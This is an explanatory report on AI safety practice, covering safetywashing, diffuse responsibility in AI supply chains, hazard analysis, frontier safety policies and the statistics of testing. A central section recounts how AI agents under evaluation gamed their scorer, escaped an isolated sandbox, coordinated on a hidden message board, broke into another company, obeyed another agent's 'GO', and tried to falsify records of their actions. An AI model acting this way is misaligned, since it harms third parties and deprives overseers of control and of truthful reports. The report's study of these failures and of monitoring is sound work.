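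MT-Bench measures whether people like the answers, so it was arguably a poor example of a safety test. This is close to the worry Ren and colleagues raise, that companies can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They found that many other safety benchmarks also correlate highly with capability, and concluded that it is difficult to guess in advance which ones will be distinct from it. They therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. However, a low correlation does not guarantee quality, since a benchmark that gave models random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

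The improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. An assistant that understands instructions better will probably delete fewer files by mistake, even if its makers were only trying to make it cleverer. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but point out that such systems could do more harm if misused. They want to reserve the word "safety" for research that improves safety more than general progress would. This is a sensible test of whether researchers are making an extra effort, but it is too strict as a test of whether a system has become safer.

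The same paper can count as safety research under one definition but not the other. Suppose a researcher who wants to prevent accidents finds a way to make image classifiers more accurate on blurred pictures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably count the paper as safety research. Ren's team would first ask whether a larger classifier would have done just as well.

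## Who in an engineering team takes responsibility for risks?

Researchers often leave it to practitioners to prevent harm. In interviews, many practitioners say that this is the job of the customer, the supplier or another team, though they usually accept that harm is possible.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies and universities and in open-source projects. Developers usually assemble such systems from modules, self-contained pieces of software that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. The interviewees pictured a chain with general-purpose tools at the top and finished products at the bottom, and almost all of them placed responsibility for harm somewhere other than their own place in the chain.

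Near the top of the supply chain, one engineer compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a manufacturer of gun barrels. He didn't see how he could prevent the harm, since he hadn't made the gun. Halfway down the chain, an engineer had built a translation demo from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because it was open source, and he left it to whichever client deployed the service to deal with biased translations. Near the bottom, a technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

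These people were not indifferent to harm, and some acted when they saw the consequences for themselves. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. She realised that the "object tracking" the client wanted would count their breaks as idle time, and her team put the project off until the client went away. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?).

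Developers were passing on responsibility for risks before today's language models existed. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 study of industry developers, found that even those committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to their users. They thought of harm as mostly physical. However, one developer who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

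### Builders of AI agents

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent replication. It is a study of agents, AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision, based on interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer ranked five risks to their product, then took one that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the precautions against each.

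Fifteen of the 35 described taking only limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to lie outside their own role. One said he could make his agent as reproducible as possible, and that anything more was the organisation's responsibility. Another depended on a tool with a security flaw. The team in charge of the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so his own team had to work around it.

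However, these developers had thought a good deal about what their agents might do wrong. Nineteen discussed inaccuracy, which gets worse as errors build up over a long task. Ten discussed damage to the tools and data that an agent can reach, and eight discussed agents that break their own rules. A cybersecurity team noticed one agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder. The developers had thought much less about effects outside the product, such as job losses.

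IBM's developers may be more careful than most, because Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, at a company with an AI ethics board. The developers also built products on top of language models, so the study provides little evidence about people who train the models.

### A medical model passes through four hands

Widder and Nafus interviewed a student who was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. He did not know how the images had been made, or even what the X-ray machine looked like. A gap in knowledge like this can harm patients even if nobody does their own job badly.

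Suppose a research group collects chest X-rays from several large hospitals. A university team uses them to train a model that scores each scan for signs of cancer. A software company builds the model into a program that puts the highest-scoring scans first in a radiologist's queue, and a small clinic buys the program. The clinic takes 40% of its scans with a portable machine, which produces poorer images, but only 1% of the original scans came from such machines.

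| Who | Knows | Assumes | Does not examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | Which machines produced the scans | Model builders will check whether the mix suits them | Whether there are enough portable scans to learn from |
| Model builder | The average detection rate on scans kept back from training | Future scans will be similar | The detection rate for each type of machine |
| Integrator | How the program sorts the queue | The published detection rate holds everywhere | What happens to a patient whose scan goes to the bottom |
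| Clinic | Its own machines and patients | The supplier tested the program for clinics like this one | How many low-scoring scans show cancer |

Say the model detects 95% of cancers on ordinary scans and 70% on portable ones, and that cancer is equally common in both. The model builder's test gives

$$0.99\times 95\% + 0.01\times 70\% \approx 94.8\%,$$

but at the clinic the rate is

$$0.60\times 95\% + 0.40\times 70\% = 85\%.$$

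The model therefore misses about three times as many cancers at the clinic as expected from the test. The queue makes each miss worse, because a patient whose cancer the model misses waits longer than if the clinic read scans in order of arrival. The model builder could not have foreseen this delay without knowing about the queue.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of an AI system may not know about risks that arose earlier. Suppliers may withhold what they know, often for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only when someone uses the system. All three could affect the clinic. If it later discovers the problem, it may struggle to find who can fix it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault"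 environment, in which poor record-keeping lets each participant plausibly blame another.

### What a hazard analysis would ask

Safety engineers have methods for finding such problems before anyone gets hurt. In a hazard analysis, a team searches systematically for ways a system could cause harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six companies whether two such methods would suit machine learning. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, but only two were engineers.

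The older method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists everything that a system or process has to do, and asks how each item could fail, why, and with what effect. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), likelihood ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D.$$

(Rismani and colleagues describe the last scale as running from least to most likely to be detected. Engineers normally run it the other way, since otherwise a fault would look worse the easier it was to catch.)

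In the X-ray example, the team would ask the dataset maker how the data could fail to represent a future clinic, and the model builder which kinds of scan the model handles worst. Missed cancers on portable scans might score $9\times 6\times 8=432$ and occasional program crashes might score $4\times 5\times 1=20$, so the team would deal with the missed cancers first. The formula can also mislead, because it gives a rare, hidden catastrophe ($10\times 1\times 10$) the same 100 points as a moderate fault that is fairly common and not too hard to spot ($5\times 5\times 4$).

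System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better at finding harm caused by interactions between parts that all work as specified. The team starts with the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death after a late diagnosis. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every action, the team asks what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it wrongly or took it at the wrong time.

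One such action is moving a scan down the queue, which is unsafe if the scan shows cancer. The radiologist could override the program, but may not see the scan for days. The diagram would also show that nobody tells the model builder when a low-scoring scan turns out to contain a tumour. The team could then have the radiologist promptly read a random sample of low-scoring scans and report any missed tumours to the builder.

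Rismani's interviewees liked the structure of both methods, but one product manager thought they were so far from the engineering culture of technology companies that using them would mean hiring an entirely new type of person. Interviewees also doubted that the methods would work for a general-purpose model, which has no single use to analyse. Even when the use is clear, the model is hard to break down because no identifiable part of it performs a given function. A team can therefore analyse everything around the model and still not know how the model will behave, which supports the claim that AI lacks a safety theory.

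This study can't show whether hazard analysis prevents harm. None of the practitioners had expertise in safety engineering, and they gave their first impressions after a roughly five-minute introduction to each method. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study, with eight participants, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

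### Why people pass risks on

In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviewed the literature and identified four common barriers: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the modular supply chain, and organisational culture. The interviews also provide evidence for two personal explanations, lack of training and motivated reasoning.

**Lack of training.** Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, and 18 had seen such consequences from their own work, but none looked for them proactively. Many wanted guidelines or examples, and one new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

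Some researchers relied on their university's ethics board, although American rules limit these boards to protecting study participants. Some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared their students, while some students assumed that their advisers had already screened a project for risks. So even a professor and student working as a pair can each leave the risks to the other.

Training alone would not be enough. The developers in Lee and colleagues' study could name many risks, but 13 of the 35 said that mature ways of controlling them did not yet exist. Many of the available controls made agents less useful, for instance by restricting them to a fixed sequence of steps. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves used language models.

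*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff but put launch dates first. The study drew on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on ethics at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and other events. One intern had to show that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because of constant reorganisations. Some ethics staff had more success when they avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

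Lee and colleagues found similar pressures. Twenty-two of their developers mentioned the engineering cost of precautions, ten mentioned competing business priorities and nine mentioned lack of time. Eleven gave some risks higher priority because of laws and regulations. The developers broadly attended to risks that threatened the product and neglected those that fell on outsiders, as one would expect if incentives matter a great deal.

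The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study generally could not order changes to a product. One left his company because he expected to become a whistle-blower without any protection. Ethics staff may be inclined to blame managers, but some of the developers in Widder and Nafus's study also had little say. One learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but regretted having had no chance to take part in it.

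People may also believe their work is safe because they want it to be. Several researchers in Do and colleagues' study thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. Many thought their work was at too early a stage for misuse to matter, but none could say at what stage it would begin to matter. A director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because ethical issues rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of the business, for racially biased algorithms.

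In a 2023 essay, Bengio gave a similar explanation for his own earlier inattention to catastrophic risk. He wrote that it is hard for AI researchers to accept that work they value might do enormous harm. He had signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety, so ignorance can't fully explain his inattention. His account is believable partly because it is unflattering, but it is one person's description of his own thinking, given after he had changed his mind. Interviews can't establish how common motivated reasoning is, since a researcher who says that a project is harmless may be right.

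Of these explanations, incentives and lack of power probably matter most. The division of labour explains how two teams can both overlook a risk, but not why nobody is assigned to deal with it. Companies also divide up the work of billing customers, but they make sure that somebody sends the bills. Outside pressure can change what people do without new training, as when conference ethics reviewers persuaded authors to revise their papers. But these studies are small, and their participants were mostly volunteers. They mainly concern bias, privacy and faulty products, so they are much weaker evidence about how engineers treat the risk of losing control of an AI system.

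### Dividing the work and owning the whole

Engineers can fairly reply that dividing responsibility is normal. No engineer can understand every part of a large system, and modules let people improve one part without relearning the rest. A company that makes valves does not have to certify every chemical plant that uses them, but it does have to state the pressure at which a valve will fail, and somebody at the plant has to check that the pressure stays below that.

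Dividing responsibility for AI safely would similarly require each supplier to tell the next what its component can't do. Somebody would also have to be responsible for the whole system, with enough knowledge to look for dangerous combinations of components and enough authority to stop a launch. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way to model who is responsible for what in safety-critical systems that use AI, so that an organisation can assign these roles during development rather than argue about them after an accident.

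Experts and developers disagree about who should be most responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of 272 experts, panellists rated how responsible seven kinds of organisation or person were for addressing each of 24 risks. On a five-point scale, the developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the panel considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. But many developers in the interview studies expected the customer or the user to take responsibility.

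The survey's definition of responsibility partly explains the experts' answer. It combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and the degree to which it causes the harm, so large companies with skilled staff were likely to score highly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes a middle position, in which the organisation using a system remains primarily responsible, but suppliers answer for the risks they shape.

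In the X-ray example, the integrator is probably the best owner of the whole system, because it decided to use the scores to sort patients. It could require the model builder to provide detection rates for each type of machine, and the clinic to report missed cancers. An owner is harder to find when the component is a general-purpose language model. The developer cannot list everything customers will do with the model, and customers cannot inspect how it was trained or work out how it will behave. Perhaps neither knows enough to own the whole system alone.

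## Have the leading AI companies prepared for the risks they describe?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so their companies can't claim to be unaware of it. These companies have prepared more than most academics or product teams, with written safety policies, specialist staff and published tests. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not applied some of its best precautions to the test and took more than a week to find out what its agents had done.

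### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's public plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research institute GovAI.

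Anthropic (2026) describes the basic idea as an "if-then" commitment. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such a model include programs that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic first put such protections in place in May 2025.

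Evaluation is the weakest step. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, since knowing biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but a company that isn't sure whether its model has crossed a threshold will struggle to persuade rivals or governments to act.

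OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broadly similar. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also announced a new if-then rule. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, OpenAI must monitor the model's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. For the more powerful Astra models, which may have critical hacking abilities, the rule covers all tool use.

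### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises three of the thresholds in version 3.4.

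| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI with enough access and ability to sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
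| AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish the results | Make a strong argument that covers misuse, malicious employees and AI systems with dangerous goals |

The difference is clearest in the second row, where Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to rule out the danger but commits itself only to reporting on it. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee that it will.

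Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show their risks are under control, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against companies with weak safeguards, which seems to be the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and a clarification in April confirmed that it remains free to do so.

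The third threshold also changed in a way that critics could fairly call convenient. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that month, and it now promises a broader risk report every three to six months.

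The replacement is much harder to reach. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research makes AI progress twice as fast. Anthropic explains the second condition with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one:

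$$(3\times 3)^2 = 81,$$

or an 81-fold improvement in a year. In July Anthropic added that it would not count a case in which AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant. Its reason was that such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. This means that AI could be contributing a great deal to research without meeting the second condition, as long as something else was slowing progress down.

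Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They point out that the old pledge was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

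But a pause would have shown the public that the company thought the danger was serious, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report will get the same reaction. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Being honest about the change only partly addresses that complaint, because Anthropic had let people believe for over two years that the commitment was firmer than it was.

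### A C+ for the best company

The most detailed independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistle-blower protection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area on an American academic scale, and the institute averaged the grades.

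Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that category, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed it. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a dangerous level of capability.

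These grades are expert opinion, and the experts are not neutral about the charge. The seven included Russell, who has done as much as anyone to popularise it, and David Krueger, who told the Los Angeles Times that "We need to stop AI now." Companies also get credit in the index for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's questionnaire, neither of which restricts what a model can do. Small changes in a grade mean little, since OpenAI lost the C+ it had received the previous winter by scoring 2.28 instead of the required 2.3.

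eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and its reviewers praised the company's broad tests and use of outside testers. In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped during one of its risk evaluations. But the reviewers had identified a related weakness and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, rather than afterwards.

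### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, partly to decide which safeguards they needed before release. It used ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and recover a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from agents working on other tasks. The main model was experimental, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

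The agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI service that they were allowed to use for something else. They also found a way onto the internet. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an operation that lasted several days. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

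In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for breaking into Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass as legitimate. They weren't looking for the test answers, because they had worked out how to produce those within hours. Agents that had read a public description of ExploitGym expected the scorer to check how they had got each code. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

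The table shows the safeguards that might have stopped them, based on OpenAI's account.

| Safeguard | What happened | OpenAI's later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | The agents got around it by combining previously unknown security flaws | OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand |
| Safeguards used for public products | OpenAI did not apply them to this evaluation | The product's instructions and supporting software can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
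| Automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI used it on much other work, but not on this evaluation | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |
| Reporting of warning signs within the company | A team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related incident in July did not grasp their significance | The early signs should have led to a quicker response |

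The last row is probably the most damaging for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the service that hosted their message board. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, incidentally wiping the board. They then let the evaluations resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

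OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, nine days after it began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

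OpenAI's claim about monitoring is plausible but probably optimistic. During the investigation, the company improved its monitors using what it had learned about the incident, and its estimate is for the improved monitors. Some agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. Greenblatt reports such attempts in more than 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues examined, though the examples they saw were crude tests that a reader would easily notice.

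Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the company's account of its safeguards. The METR and Redwood team worked for only six days, and its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The team did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, which could help outsiders understand why the agents behaved as they did.

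### Had anyone predicted this?

People had predicted the general kind of failure for years, though not the particular route. The incident began with reward hacking, one of the five problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described ten years earlier. OpenAI's own account includes a well-known early example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle and collect the same targets. As the argument about instrumental convergence predicts, some agents also went after passwords and access that had no immediate connection with their tasks but might be useful later.

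A closer look at the test would have given a more specific warning. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that a given task came up was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as high for the unsolved tasks as for the rest. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they were allowed to reason. A safety engineer asking what would happen if a task had no solution might well have seen part of this coming.

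It would have been much harder to foresee how the agents influenced each other. OpenAI believes their unauthorised cooperation grew out of ordinary training that taught agents to work together. It reviewed one training run and found that serious cases became more common as training went on. In one exchange, an agent recognised in its reasoning that attacking a real company went beyond its instructions. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning.

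The incident therefore supports both criticisms of AI researchers. OpenAI had monitoring it did not use and warnings that did not reach the right people, and it could have fixed both without new science. It also had no theory to predict that teaching agents to cooperate would lead to a secret message board. The first failing probably mattered more in July, because if OpenAI is right about its monitors, they would have caught the agents before anyone understood why they were misbehaving.

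Anthropic has also disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It was presumably relying on the tests being unable to reach real systems. Setting up a test correctly is ordinary engineering, so this incident is better evidence of carelessness than of a missing theory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had recently documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to record such cases systematically and let independent researchers study, or at least review, the most serious ones.

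### What OpenAI changed

In response, OpenAI locked away the experimental model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI said on 26 August that this work had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It restarted the large run two days later, according to *Path to Astra*, a company post from September.

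OpenAI's monitors now page researchers and security engineers when an agent does something dangerous. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

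These measures address the known causes well, but OpenAI has not solved the underlying problem. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, said that OpenAI held back a more powerful model in late September. Another Reuters report identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This time OpenAI found the fault and postponed the release before customers could use the model. The delay is some of the better evidence that the company's concern affects its decisions, although OpenAI and Anthropic both launched other new models that month.

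OpenAI also deserves some credit for openness. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and published its own 37-page report. METR took no payment for the work and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. Companies in most industries would hesitate to give outside critics this much material about an embarrassing failure.

### What the staff say

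In July, hundreds of AI company employees, including co-founders of the laboratories, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were playing down how powerful their systems would become. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that several prominent researchers had backed him. One was Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

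Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has collected video statements from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the companies as "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". Staff also said their employers celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution.

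These volunteers are probably not typical of their colleagues, but their statements are useful evidence about working conditions because insiders can see who gets praised and whether anyone listens to warnings. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that the organisation had become more divided into separate teams and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Similarly, according to OpenAI's report, one team's observations in May 2026 did not inform the response in July.

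Some outsiders suspect that companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. The staff in Palisade's videos insisted that their fears were sincere. Reuters reported that Anthropic plans to warn investors, when it first sells shares to the public, that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Whatever its executives privately believe, the company evidently takes the subject seriously enough to include it in a legal document.

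### Would one company's restraint help?

An essay republished by Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, gives three reasons why companies keep building something they say might kill everyone. They expect enormous benefits, they think they can learn to make powerful AI safe only by building it, and they believe a less responsible rival would build it anyway. Anthropic used the third reason to justify version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

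This argument needs more than the fact that rivals will carry on. Suppose that three companies each have an independent chance $r$ of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-r)^3.$$

If $r$ is 5%, the total is about 14%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 10%. Stopping would increase the total only if it raised each remaining company's chance from 5% to more than about 7.4%. The remaining companies might, for instance, lose the benefit of the first company's safety research or feel less pressure to match its standards. Anthropic believes that something like this would happen, but it has not shown how large the effect would be.

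Anthropic's own account includes some evidence that one company can influence the others. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced similar safeguards against biological weapons. But Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that four companies had weakened theirs, though the finding doesn't show that Anthropic caused the others to do so.

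In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Such appeals are usually conditional. The Future of Life Institute observed that when Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, all three said it would depend on other well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

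Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, thinks the companies are exaggerating how far this is "a pure coordination problem". He says anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". OpenAI gave his view some support in August, when it paused important training without waiting for Anthropic or China to do the same. But that pause was short and followed a public scandal. A company would find it much harder to stop for a year over a danger that had not yet caused a scandal, and none of the leading developers has tried.

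## Can testing show that an AI system is safe?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment that the company had tested. AI companies rely heavily on tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. A clean result can support a moderate claim, such as that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in a thousand conversations of the kind the testers tried, but it can't establish the extremely low failure rates that people expect of aircraft controls. Even the moderate claims are weaker when the system is a learned model.

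### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a system $n$ times and it never fails. If each run has the same chance $p$ of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ would make a clean record very unlikely. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of $p$ that would produce the record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they can't rule out satisfies

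$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. This calculation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, since the true rate may be zero.

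Bringing the limit on the failure rate down to one in a million takes about 3 million test runs without a failure. A developer can manage that for a chatbot, because many copies can answer test questions at once. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean at least 700 failures a week. Those failures would be a nuisance if they were bad soup recipes, but a disaster if they were working instructions for making nerve gas.

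The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. To demonstrate this failure rate by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 34 years, during which nobody could change the design.

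### What this meant for critical software

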